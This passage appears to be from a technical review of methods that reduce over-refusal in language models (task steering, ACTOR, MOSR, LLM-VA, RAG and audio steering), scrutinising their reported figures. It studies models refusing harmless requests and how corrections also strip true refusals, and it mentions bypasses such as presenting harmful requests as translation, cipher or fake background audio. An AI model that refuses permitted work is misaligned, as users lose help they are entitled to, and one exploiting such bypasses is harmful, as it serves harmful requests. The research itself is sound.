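The full method left six fewer refusals than strong steering without task vectors, a difference too small to establish much on 48 prompts. But the quality of the replies differed greatly. Strong steering without task vectors turned one refusal into a string of repeated words and another into garbled Nepali, and the judge classified both as direct answers. The refusal count therefore understates the advantage of the task vectors, and some of the full method's 35 corrections may also be poor answers.

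The test prompts may not have been entirely new to the method. The appendix reports that the layer scores for Llama came from 28 refused translation prompts and 20 refused sentiment prompts. The later geometric study reports exactly the same numbers of false refusals among its 270 evaluation prompts. A training set three times the size of the test set should contain around 140 false refusals rather than 48. Unless the match is a coincidence, the test prompts were used at least to choose the layers, which would make the results look better than they would on new prompts.

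The per-task figures also fit the totals poorly. Qwen's refusal rate on decryption fell only from 63.3% to 43.3%. Those rates require at least 30 prompts, so the model would still have refused at least 13. Qwen's whole test had only 8 false refusals left, so the two results must come from different prompts or runs.

The MMLU results provide little evidence about damage to general ability. Exam questions don't match any stored task, so a working gate leaves them unsteered and accuracy can't change. The test therefore shows at most that the gate stayed off. Qwen's score of 28.4%, the same before and after, is also close to the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions. A test of translation quality or sentiment accuracy would be needed to detect damage on the prompts that the method steers.

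Steering added about 0.2 seconds to short replies and had little effect on the total time for long ones. The store for five tasks took up 847 MB. The centroids and vectors would need only about 1 MB, so the store presumably also held other data. Four to eight examples each of answered and refused prompts were enough to add a task. The method can't steer prompts in batches, which would matter for a busy service.

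### The cost in true refusals

The original tests of SafeConstellations did not report how often models refused harmful requests after steering. The later study by Maskey and colleagues reported this rate and compared the method with ablating the general refusal direction.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Ablating the refusal direction | Task steering |
|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate | 55% → 25% | 55% → 0% |
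| True refusal rate | 65% → 20% | 65% → 30% |
| Suppression ratio | 0.67 | 1.57 |

The suppression ratio divides the fall in false refusals by the fall in true refusals, both in percentage points:

Ablation: (55 − 25) / (65 − 20) = 30 / 45 = 0.67

Task steering: (55 − 0) / (65 − 30) = 55 / 35 = 1.57

Task steering removed more false refusals than true ones, while ablation did the opposite. But task steering still removed more than half of the true refusals, raising the share of harmful prompts the model answered from 35% to 70%.

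With equal numbers of benign and harmful prompts, the suppression ratio is the number of benign prompts newly answered for each harmful answer added. Task steering's ratio of 1.57 is poor. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the orthogonalised vector recovered about five benign answers per harmful one on the same model, although with different prompts. The ratio also ignores the size of the benefit. A method that cut false refusals from 55% to 53% and true refusals from 65% to 64% would score 2, higher than task steering, despite correcting very few false refusals.

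The number of prompts used to calculate these rates is unclear. Every rate in the table is a multiple of five, which would fit groups of 20. In that case, ablation left 4 true refusals and task steering left 6, a difference that chance could easily produce. The advantage on false refusals, 0 against 5, would be somewhat less likely to be due to chance. The fall in true refusals from 13 to 6 would also be large enough to take seriously, though its exact size would be uncertain.

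A gate that steers only benign tasks should not have affected direct requests for harmful instructions, so one explanation is that many of the harmful prompts were wrapped in a benign task. The SafeConstellations data include 82 adversarial prompts inside requests for translation or sentiment analysis. Maskey and colleagues write that a model should refuse such prompts whatever the task, but their gate depends only on the task, so it would steer these prompts towards an answer. An attacker could exploit this by presenting a harmful request as text to translate.

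### Whether translating harmful text is benign

How to interpret these results depends on what counts as a false refusal. SafeConstellations treats translation, sentiment analysis, decryption and answering questions from a supplied text as benign, regardless of the content, so refusing to translate "How do I blow up a house?" counts as a false refusal. It excludes rephrasing because someone could misuse the rephrased text.

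Such cases make up most of the data. Leaving out rephrasing, the benchmark has 804 prompts for the four benign tasks. In 597 of them (74%), the text to be processed is harmful or an encrypted version of harmful text. Another 177 contain text labelled safe, and the other 30 concern supplied documents. Someone who thinks a model should refuse to translate harmful text would therefore count many of the corrected refusals as new harmful answers.

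These tasks are arguably benign because the user already has the text. A moderator has to know whether a message in another language is a threat, and a court may need an exact translation of it. Many of the harmful texts in this benchmark are also just short requests or the opening words of an answer, such as an offer to explain how to steal confidential information, so translating them reveals nothing about how to commit the crime.

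That argument is weaker for complete instructions. Translating a working recipe for a weapon makes it usable to people who couldn't read the original. Decryption can also make a harmful text readable, and users can write a request in cipher to get past a model's refusal training. But sentiment analysis outputs a single label, which can't pass on instructions from the text.

In the later study, Maskey and colleagues partly recognise this distinction. In their larger data set, they separate tasks that return a limited analysis from those that generate new text, such as drafting a message. They count some refusals of the second kind as justified because the output could restate harmful content. But they put translation in the first group, even though it restates the whole text. A stricter rule would apply the same test to the output of translation and decryption, and exempt only tasks such as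 labelling and tagging.

The broader definition may be right for a company that translates court records, since the company can limit access to suitable users. The developer of a general chatbot can't assume that translation requests come from such users. SafeConstellations lets the developer choose which tasks count as benign, so it can support either definition, but the published results use only the broader one.

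### One direction or several

Maskey and colleagues conclude that a single direction for all tasks can't correct false refusals precisely. Yet Wang and colleagues' orthogonalised vector raised Llama-2-7B's compliance on OR-Bench-Hard by about 51 points, with hardly any measured increase in compliance with harmful requests.

The geometric study ablated the general refusal direction, while Wang and colleagues ablated a false-refusal vector orthogonalised against that direction. The geometric study didn't test their method, so the suppression ratio of 0.67 isn't evidence against it.

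The prompts also differ. OR-Bench consists mostly of direct questions and instructions, so its refused prompts are similar in form to the ordinary harmless prompts used for comparison. One vector can work well on prompts of this kind and still fail on translation or sentiment analysis. The false refusals that remained after ablating the orthogonalised vector may also depend on other directions.

Different refusals may also share part of their mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that the directions for different sets of refusals typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a subject or style.

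Their ablation results are consistent with this. In Llama-3-8B, ablating a direction computed from any one set turned between 14% and 39% of refusals of harmful prompts into answers, while a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets did so for 69.5%. So a single vector can have broad effects if it is computed from sufficiently varied prompts. However, these were correct refusals of harmful prompts, and what the directions have in common may be what orthogonalisation has to protect.

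*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence of a limit to this. It reports that even five directions together failed to capture refusal in general contexts, as distinct from refusal triggered by safety training, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

The most direct test would be to compute an orthogonalised vector from OR-Bench and apply it to falsely refused translation and sentiment prompts. If the vector worked as well as one made for each task, the task clusters would matter little for steering. If it failed on those prompts but worked on direct questions, both groups would be right about the prompts they studied.

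### Steering by the reason for refusal

Categorical Steering also uses several vectors, but it sorts prompts by the reason for refusing them. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to begin each reply with a marker. One marker introduces an answer, and five others introduce refusals of requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities, treat it as a person or raise safety concerns.

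For each category, Alagharu and colleagues compute a difference-in-means vector, with benign prompts as the comparison group. They set small entries to zero, which should limit side effects, and scale the result to length 1. During use, a linear classifier called a probe estimates from the activation h how likely the prompt is to be one that the model should refuse:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

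where w and b are learned. If p is above a threshold, the method steers towards refusal, and otherwise away from it. The most probable of the five refusal markers determines which vector it uses, and it applies that vector at layer 18 for every generated token.

The table shows refusal rates in percent, as classified by Llama 3.3 70B.

| Prompts | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard | 23.9 | 5.8 |
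| XSTest, safe | 28.0 | 3.6 |
| All benign sets, average | 17.1 | 3.4 |
| XSTest, unsafe | 94.5 | 99.0 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial and harmful | 20.5 | 44.6 |
| All harmful sets, average | 65.2 | 79.4 |

On XSTest, these rates mean the model refused 9 safe prompts instead of 70 and answered 2 unsafe ones instead of 11. Unlike the task steering in the previous comparison, the method improved both results. The probe, which does the same job as the gate in SCANS, may account for much of the improvement.

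The steered model still answered more than half of the harmful adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, whereas the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 77.4% of them without steering. The special fine-tuning had made the model far more vulnerable to these prompts, and steering only partly reversed this.

It is also unclear how much the categories contribute. Alagharu and colleagues didn't test an ordinary refusal vector with the same probe, but they tested a single vector learned from a mixture of the five categories. It reduced average over-refusal to 8.2% and raised average refusal of harmful prompts to 78.1%. The separate vectors did better on benign prompts and about equally well on harmful ones, but the two versions also applied the steering differently.

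Other work suggests that the category affects the wording of a refusal more than its likelihood. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B on ordinary questions with two sets of features. One set made it describe learning Spanish as potentially dangerous, and the other made it reply that, as a language model, it couldn't learn a language. The two sets caused refusals at similar rates, on 8 and 7 of 50 questions.

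With Categorical Steering, average accuracy on general ability benchmarks fell only from 55.24% to 55.22%. But standard versions of several of these benchmarks compare the probabilities of fixed answers, while the method steers newly generated tokens, so the tests may barely have measured its effect. The fine-tuned model scored 59.07% on MMLU with and without steering, compared with 64.77% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, so a developer who adopts the fine-tuned model may lose more general ability from that change than from steering.

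The need for that model is the main practical restriction. When Alagharu and colleagues applied the mixed vector to Llama 3 8B Instruct without retraining it, average over-refusal fell only from 29.4% to 27.9%, and refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 8.4% to 11.2%. The effect was larger in a DeepSeek model built on Llama, where average over-refusal fell from 56.9% to 50.6%.

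## Training one layer to make the shift

Fine-tuning can use a refusal vector as a training signal, so that the model learns to shift its own activations and needs no steering afterwards. ACTOR (Activation-Based Training for Over-Refusal Reduction) fine-tunes a single layer this way. Dabas, Chen and colleagues presented it in *Just Enough Shifts* at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

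In one of their examples, someone designing a board game about fictional families asked how players could claim more children than they have without the rule enforcer noticing. Llama-2-7B refused on the grounds that cheating is unfair. After the training, it suggested forging birth certificates and keeping a private ledger of the children's ages.

### How far to shift each prompt

Dabas and colleagues compute the ordinary refusal vector r from 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts. They treat the part of an activation x that lies along r, (r̂ · x) r̂, as the component that causes refusal.

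They first trained the model to shift every activation by the same multiple of r, but its replies became nonsense. To find how large a shift each prompt needed, they took falsely refused prompts and subtracted γr, raising γ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 until the model answered. Prompts with larger projections onto r tended to need a larger γ. The researchers call the correlation of 0.63 strong, but the projection explains only about 40% of the variation in the shift needed.

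The training target is therefore a shift in proportion to the projection:

x* = x − α (r̂ · x) r̂ for borderline and ordinary harmless prompts

x* = x + α (r̂ · x) r̂ for harmful prompts

With α = 1, the first target would be a full ablation of r. Dabas and colleagues contrast their method with vector ablation, which they describe as applying the same offset to every input. That describes how SCANS treats all prompts in one class, but ablation, like ACTOR's first target, removes more from an activation with a larger component along the vector. ACTOR mainly adds the opposite target for harmful prompts. The training labels replace the SCANS gate, and after training the layer itself has to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones.

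In the two-dimensional example from the first section, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the model refuses when the reading along r̂ exceeds 4.5, and the Python question at (4, 3) has a reading of 4.8. With α = 0.1, its target is

x* = (4, 3) − 0.1 × 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.71, 2.62)

which has a reading of 4.32, so a model that reached the target would answer. The harmful mean at (4, 6) has a reading of 7.2, and its target raises this to 7.92.

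However, the shift isn't exactly "just enough". The Python question's reading needed to fall by only 0.3, or 6%, while a borderline prompt's reading of 6 would need to fall by 1.5, or 25%. A fixed 10% reduction is too large for the first and too small for the second. Dabas and colleagues justify the fixed fraction with a similar threshold model, but their argument holds only for prompts close to the threshold.

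### The loss and the layer

The loss for each prompt is

L = 1 − cos(x, x*)

where x is the activation that the model produces and x* is its target. For the Python question the loss is about 0.0004.

The best values of α were 0.0015 for Llama-2-7B, 0.0004 for Llama-2-13B and 0.003 for Gemma-7B, all much smaller than 0.1. Higher values quickly weakened refusal of harmful prompts. Small shifts can add up because training recomputes the target from the model's current activation before each update. At α = 0.0015, the Python question would fall below the threshold after 43 updates if each one reached its target exactly. The loss has no term that stops the shift once the model answers, so the shift's final strength also depends on how long training lasts.

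Dabas and colleagues chose the layer by its silhouette score, the measure of separation that Maskey and colleagues applied to task clusters. Layer 13 of Llama-2-7B separated harmful from harmless prompts best, scoring 0.72, while the first ten layers averaged 0.47. According to the pseudocode, training changes only the weights of that layer, although one sentence in the main text refers to the parameters before it. When they used layer 5 or 25 instead, average compliance on borderline prompts stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained model's.

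The training data consisted of the HEx-PHI harmful prompts, 210 ordinary prompts and 25 borderline prompts from each of four collections. Training requires no written replies, because the loss compares activations. Three passes through the data took 4 minutes on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning on written replies. With only 10 borderline prompts, ACTOR reached 89.7% average compliance on Llama-2-7B, compared with 90.7% with the full set. The training probably produces a general shift away from refusal, which the harmful examples limit, because so few borderline prompts can hardly teach a model to judge many kinds separately.

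### Results against steering and ordinary fine-tuning

The borderline test prompts came from XSTest, OKTest, PHTest, OR-Bench-Hard and SCOPE. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows, in percent, average compliance across these five sets and compliance with harmful prompts from AdvBench.

| Model | Borderline prompts answered | Gain in points | AdvBench prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 → 90.7 | 29.2 | 0.4 → 1.0 |
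| Llama-2-13B | 60.5 → 84.1 | 23.6 | 0 → 0.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 71.8 → 77.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 → 7.5 |

Dabas and colleagues report the gains as 47.5%, 39.1% and 7.3%, which are relative to the starting rates.

The AdvBench rates for Llama-2-7B are consistent with 2 harmful answers out of 520 before training and 5 after. With equal numbers of borderline and harmful prompts, training would recover about 50 answers to borderline prompts for each harmful answer it added. The three extra harmful answers could be chance, but the true increase could also be about 1.9 percentage points, which would lower the ratio to about 15 to 1. For Gemma-7B, the measured ratio is only 3.5 to 1.

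Dabas and colleagues didn't test the unsafe XSTest prompts or any adversarial prompts. As with SCANS, testing on AdvBench alone could miss a serious loss of safety.

They also ran other methods on Llama-2-7B. All figures are percentages of prompts answered.

| Method | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest, safe | Average of five borderline sets | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.5 | 80.0 | 61.5 | 0.4 |
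| ACTOR | 76.3 | 95.3 | 90.7 | 1.0 |
| Vector ablation | 69.2 | 90.7 | 86.4 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.2 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 1.0 |
| SCANS | 40.5 | 95.3 | 80.4 | 0.8 |

ACTOR's average is 4.4 points higher than vector ablation's and 9.5 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's. On Gemma-7B, it led vector ablation by only 1.4 points on borderline prompts, but it also answered fewer harmful prompts (7.5% versus 9.0%). SCANS made Gemma-7B worse, lowering average compliance from 71.8% to 63.5%.

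ACTOR's reported lead over ordinary fine-tuning may be overstated. For ordinary fine-tuning, Dabas and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, which is a hundred times the rate they used for ACTOR and unusually high if the training covers a whole model. For ACTOR, they tried several values of α and reported the best results. The untrained model also answered far more borderline prompts in their tests than in other studies, which found compliance of 42% on XSTest and 9% to 15% on OR-Bench-Hard. Differences in judging or prompting probably explain this, so readers can compare methods within the table but not with results from other studies.

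Four of the five test sets also supplied training prompts, but no prompt was used for both training and testing. None of the training prompts came from OKTest, and compliance there still rose from 76.0% to 93.7%. In a stricter check, the only borderline prompts in training were 25 from XSTest, and the model then answered 73.1% of OR-Bench-Hard. When the 25 prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard instead, it answered 94.7% of XSTest. Vector ablation depended more on the source of its vector, and its average fell from 86.4% to 63.9% when that source was OKTest instead of OR-Bench.

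General ability hardly changed. Llama-2-7B's MMLU accuracy rose from 46.8% to 47.1%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, fell from 6.23 to 6.16. The study did not test mathematics, where vector ablation most clearly reduced performance in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues.

### Safety training that spares borderline prompts

ACTOR repairs a model that already refuses too much. A method that Maskey and colleagues call MOSR instead tries to prevent over-refusal while a developer trains a model to resist adversarial prompts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained simple classifiers to tell harmful activations from ordinary ones, and found that the classifiers treated most borderline prompts as harmful. This result may be compatible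 with the harmlessness signal that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the user's instruction, because the classifiers instead read the last token of the whole input.

The training pushes the model's activations on harmful exchanges away from their original values, which also disturbs borderline prompts with similar activations. MOSR therefore gives less weight to harmful examples that resemble borderline ones. If cᵢ is the cosine similarity between harmful example i and the average borderline activation, the weight is

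wᵢ = exp(−cᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−cⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the examples in a batch and T controls how unequal the weights are. With T = 1 and two examples whose similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69.

MOSR also places the opening of a harmful answer before the refusals in its training data, so that the model learns to refuse after seeing more context. After safety training without either change, Llama-3-8B refused 74.7% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. The weighting alone reduced this to 54.6%, the added openings alone to 67.8%, and both together to 41.7%.

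The main results, in percent, average over three borderline sets and a range of attacks.

| Model | Borderline prompts refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.3 → 25.4 | 13.7 → 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1 → 14.8 | 18.1 → 17.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.5 → 21.0 | 46.1 → 12.2 |

Only Llama-3-8B improved clearly on both measures. Mistral-7B became much safer but refused more borderline prompts. It still refused far fewer than under the most restrictive competing defence, which made it refuse 81%. MOSR took an hour to train on 30,000 examples, much more time and data than ACTOR needs, but unlike ACTOR it was tested on adversarial prompts.

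*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes GOAL, a newer method that applies orthogonalisation to the training updates. GOAL finds the main directions in which harmful examples push the weights and removes those directions from the updates that borderline examples produce. The paper reports a relative improvement in over-refusal of up to 14% over the next-best method.

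### Calculating new weights

*LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also changes weights, but it calculates the change directly instead of training. At each layer, it fits two directions: a benign vector b that separates harmless from harmful prompts, and an answer vector a that separates answered from refused ones. The two were nearly at right angles in all 12 models tested, much as Zhao and colleagues had found for harmfulness and refusal.

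The method makes the second reading follow the first. If W is a layer's output matrix, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (k W b − W a) aᵀ

where a and b have length 1 and k adjusts for the different spread of the two readings. For an input h, written as a row, multiplying out gives h W′ a = k h W b, so the layer's output along a now depends only on its reading of harmlessness. Suppose k = 0.5 and a falsely refused prompt has a benign reading of 2 and an answer reading of −1. The edit changes the answer reading to 1. A harmful prompt with readings of −3 and 1 goes to −1.5, towards refusal. Because each edit affects later layers, the method repeats the whole process up to 30 times.

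The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on test prompts from the collections used to fit the vectors. A score of 1 would mean answering every harmless prompt and refusing every harmful one. AlphaSteer, the best competing method, reached about 0.69. The test used only 50 prompts from each of the four collections.

Most of the benefit disappeared on unfamiliar test sets. Across the 12 models, the average refusal rate on OR-Bench fell only from 45.3% to 41.9%, and it rose in three models. Harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from an average of 0.6% to 2.8% in the 11 models other than Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 0.6% to 7.7%, while refusals on OR-Bench fell by 1.4 points. Mistral-7B had answered over half of AdvBench before the edit and answered 27% after it, but its refusals on OR-Bench rose from 7.3% to 37.3%. Haonan Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer partly to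 differences in how the datasets define harm. They also warn that an attacker who can make a harmful prompt register as benign may now get past the refusal as well.

### Trained shifts and steering at run time

These changes add no computation to a query, just as an ablation written into the weights adds none. This is a small advantage over SCANS and ELS, which slowed generation by about 2% to 3%, and a more important one over SafeConstellations, which can't steer prompts in batches.

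Run-time steering is easier to control, because a service can change its strength or switch it off at any time. ACTOR fixes the strength, α, during training. A developer could undo the change by keeping the original layer and swapping it back in, which would take little storage because one layer holds about 3% of Llama-2-7B's weights. But each intermediate strength needs its own training run and safety tests, and the tests would take far longer than the 4 minutes of training. MOSR stores its changes as small add-on matrices, which a developer can leave out to restore the original model. Haonan Zhang and colleagues list the lack of an adjustable trade-off among LLM-VA's limitations.

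Training seems to correct some false refusals that a fixed vector does not. On OR-Bench-Hard, the model trained with ACTOR answered about 87 more of the 1,219 prompts than the model with vector ablation, even though the ablated vector came from that dataset. But these are totals, so the ACTOR model may also have refused some prompts that the ablated model answered.

ACTOR still sets its targets from a single refusal direction, though it recomputes that direction as the weights change. The training therefore does little to correct false refusals that depend on another direction. This could be a problem for translation and sentiment analysis, where Maskey and colleagues found that ablating the general refusal direction left many of Llama-3.1-8B's false refusals in place. A developer could add prompts for these tasks to the training data, but none of ACTOR's published tests cover them.

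## Retrieved documents, audio and reasoning models

A model can refuse a harmless question because of text that the user didn't write. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. If some of these passages contain harmful material, the model may refuse as if the user had asked for it.

### Harmful passages around a harmless question

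*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RagRefuse, a benchmark for over-refusals, and SafeRAG-Steering, a steering method to reduce them. One question in the benchmark asks for the clinical steps in evaluating chest pain. The passages supplied with it cover triage and heart tests, but one contains a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

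RagRefuse has 2,970 prompts, including 495 for testing. Each combines a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven passages and an instruction to use only those passages. The passages follow 15 arrangements, such as two benign passages and then a harmful one, a benign one between two harmful ones, or harmful ones only. The prompts cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a mixed group. Researchers can therefore compare the effects of the number, order and subject of the harmful passages.

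Mixing a harmful passage in with benign ones doubled Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmless questions, and going from three passages to seven in the same pattern added about 20% to 25% more refusals. The model refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law. Qwen1.5-7B seldom refused. Maskey and colleagues explain this by calling it a reasoning model that reflects before answering. But Qwen1.5-7B is an ordinary chat model from early 2024, so either the explanation or the model's name is probably wrong.

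Some of the refusals may have been correct. If every passage is harmful and none covers the user's question, a model that follows its instructions should reply that it can't find the answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separates this inability to answer from unwillingness to help. The language model that judged the RagRefuse replies classed a reply as an indirect refusal if it called the question unanswerable and suggested something else. The measured refusal rate may therefore include both. A steered model that ignored its instructions and answered from memory would count as an improvement.

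### SafeRAG-Steering

The method adds a vector that points from the model's refusals towards its own safe answers. For each prompt, Maskey and colleagues record the activations at one layer while the model replies, scale each token's activation to length 1 and average them. Two tokens with the activations (3, 4) and (0, 10) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), which average to (0.3, 0.9). The "safe region" is the set of these averages for harmless questions with benign passages that the model answered. The steering vector is

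v = (mean of the safe region) − (mean for refused harmless questions with harmful passages)

and the method adds αv to the activation of every token that the model generates.

The two groups differ in their passages as well as in their replies, so v also encodes the difference between clean and contaminated passages. Adding v might correct a refusal partly by making the model less sensitive to harmful material in the prompt, which would be dangerous when the question is harmful too. Comparing answered and refused questions that all came with harmful passages would reduce this problem. Maskey and colleagues define a set of harmful questions, but the formula for v doesn't use it. The method has no orthogonalisation, gate or equivalent step to protect true refusals.

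They chose the layer and α that produced the most direct answers on some of the harmless test questions with harmful passages. This selection used no harmful questions, so a setting that made the model answer everything would have scored perfectly.

Steering cut the false refusal rate from 53.4% to 4.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.7% to zero in Qwen1.5-7B. Maskey and colleagues state that the method preserves legitimate refusals, but they do not report how often the steered models refused the 232 harmful questions in the test set. Readers therefore cannot calculate how many answers steering recovered for each harmful answer it added. When the same group later measured true refusals under SafeConstellations, their method of steering by task, Llama-3.1-8B lost more than half of them.

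The published rates also don't fit the 263 harmless test questions, because no whole number of questions out of 263 gives 53.4%, 4.3% or 4.7%. All three rates fit 232, the number of harmful questions, but a 4.7% refusal rate on harmful questions would be remarkably low even for Qwen, so the table of counts may have its labels swapped. The rates would also fit 253 questions, which would remain if ten harmless ones had been set aside for tuning.

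Harmful compliance is especially important in RAG because the retrieved passages can supply information the model lacks. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave unsteered models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of them accurately without documents, 41.3% when one of the supplied documents contained the answer, and 4.3% when the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer. A test of SafeRAG-Steering would need harmful questions paired with documents that contain the answers.

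### Speech that depends on its background

Audio language models take recorded sound as input, so whether a borderline request is benign can depend on more than its words. For example, a speaker might ask how to cut open a man's throat, with a siren and medical equipment audible in the background. The words alone are alarming, but the background sounds suggest that the speaker is a medic treating a blocked airway.

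Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on requests of this type in *AOR-Bench*. They scripted 50 scenes in farming, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports, generated videos of them, and kept the sound. Gemini-3 proposed sentences that sound harmful but would be innocent in each scene, and then it and three other language models voted on whether each combination was benign. Ten spoken sentences per scene gave 500 recordings, and varying the voice, emotion and speed brought the total to 3,000. The same speech without the background sound serves as the harmful test.

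In a check of 50 recordings, human raters judged 92.0% of the speech harmful by itself and 95.3% of the full recordings benign. The labels are correct only if the background sound is genuine, but an attacker could play a recording of an ambulance behind a harmful request.

False refusal rates ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini-2.5. The average rate fell in every model when Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background. Many refusals therefore probably occurred because the models had failed to use the audio.

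This kind of false refusal is hard to correct with steering. Suppose a model refuses when its activation measures above 5 along the refusal direction, and a sentence produces 6.0 alone and 5.8 with its background. Lowering the activation by 0.9 makes the model answer only the version with the background, but lowering it by 1.1 makes the model answer both. If the background hardly changes the activation, the range of safe steering strengths is very narrow.

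### Steering and prompting audio models

Yang and colleagues steered the three open models in the table, using the last token's activation at one layer. They computed a difference in means, d, and subtracted it once, so that x′ = x − d. The table shows the rates before steering, in percent.

| Model | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 18.0 | 41.2 | 54.8 |
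| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8 | 83.4 | 82.8 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 26.8 | 63.6 | 68.1 |

With F for the false refusal rate and T for the true refusal rate, the combined score is

2T(1 − F) / (T + 1 − F)

and the true refusal rates in the table follow from this formula and the other two columns.

Steering lowered false refusals, but it also lowered true refusals and the combined score, so the loss of safety outweighed the gain by this measure. For small changes in Qwen2-Audio, the score falls only if true refusals drop by at least about as many points as false ones. With equal numbers of borderline and harmful requests, the model would then answer at least roughly one more harmful request for each additional borderline request it answers. In MiMo-Audio, a drop in true refusals about a quarter the size of the drop in false refusals is enough to lower the score, because the score is more sensitive to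 the lower of its two rates.

The choice of vector may explain the result. The paper describes d as the difference between refused and answered requests, but also as the difference between borderline and harmful ones. If both descriptions apply, the vector contrasts refused borderline requests with harmful requests that the model answered. Subtracting it would move every activation towards the activations the model has when it complies with a harmful request. If d is instead an ordinary refusal vector, it has the same weakness as in text models. Yang and colleagues used neither orthogonalisation nor a gate, so their result doesn't show that those methods would fail on audio.

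*SARSteer*, a 2026 conference paper on making audio models refuse harmful speech, reports that steering methods from text models fail on audio input because the activations differ too much. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by computing their vector from recordings. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, changed the internal representations of three generations of Qwen audio models to make them safer, and over-refusal rose by only 0.88% on average. They aimed to limit new false refusals, though, not to reduce the existing ones that AOR-Bench covers.

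In the AOR-Bench study, Yang and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. Their prompt has the model describe the background, identify the spoken request, infer the most plausible intent from both and then respond. False refusals fell from 43.0% to 18.0% in GPT-Audio, from 31.2% to 5.2% in Gemini-3 and from 43.2% to 20.6% in MiMo-V2-Omni. Gemini-3's rate in the main test was 43.8%, so its figures here must come from a different selection of recordings.

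This approach addresses the apparent cause of the refusals by making the model consider the background. It also works on GPT-Audio and Gemini-3, which only their developers could steer because outsiders can't access the activations. But Yang and colleagues don't report true refusal rates with the prompt. The model has to judge whether the setting makes the request "clearly benign", which might encourage it to find an innocent explanation for a harmful request. The researchers also tested steering and prompting on different models. The larger reductions from prompting therefore don't prove that it offers a better balance between the two kinds of refusal.

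### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought by default. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that this reasoning partly counteracts activation steering in one 8-billion-parameter model. If this also holds for harmless requests, a vector that corrects a false refusal in an ordinary chat model may be too weak once a reasoning model has written that the request looks dangerous. Increasing the steering strength might help, but it would also risk removing more refusals of harmful requests. The study measured the effect of steering only on harmful prompts, so the size of this problem for over-refusal is unknown. The finding suggests that developers should tune steering strength using the reasoning model's own final answers, because settings from a chat model may not carry over.

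There is little direct evidence on borderline prompts. Alagharu and colleagues steered a DeepSeek model, probably one of the company's reasoning models built on Llama, but most of its over-refusal remained. No published study appears to have steered the same model with and without its reasoning and compared the false refusals.

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) tested a different kind of refusal on a larger scale, using Qwen models and 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics. The steering applied to every generated token, including reasoning tokens. A language model judged the final answers and counted evasions and official messaging as refusals.

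Their vector adjusts the usual difference in means d for how much activations vary among prompts that the model answers:

v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of those activations, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose d = (3, 3), and the answered prompts have a variance of 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them. Ignoring λ, v = (0.33, 3). The first dimension varies widely even among answered prompts, so a difference in that dimension is weak evidence about refusal, and the formula nearly removes it. The version that worked best also gives more weight to prompts with clearer refusals or answers.

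| Qwen model | Political questions refused | JailbreakBench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92.4% → 23.8% | 99% → 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.5% → 34.7% | 98% → 78% |
| 4B, no reasoning | 89.1% → 32.7% | 99% → 55% |

With steering, the 80B model answered 233 more political questions, with no measured drop in refusals of harmful requests. But this was the best of eight combinations of vector and training data, and with the other seven the model refused 81% to 92% of JailbreakBench prompts. Steering also lowered its accuracy on hard engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%, although its accuracy on grade-school maths hardly changed.

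Both small models lost many true refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues attribute this to small models representing different kinds of refusal in similar ways. The small reasoning model lost 20 points, compared with 44 for the one without reasoning. Reasoning may have preserved some true refusals, but the two models also differ in training, and the researchers steered them at different layers and strengths.

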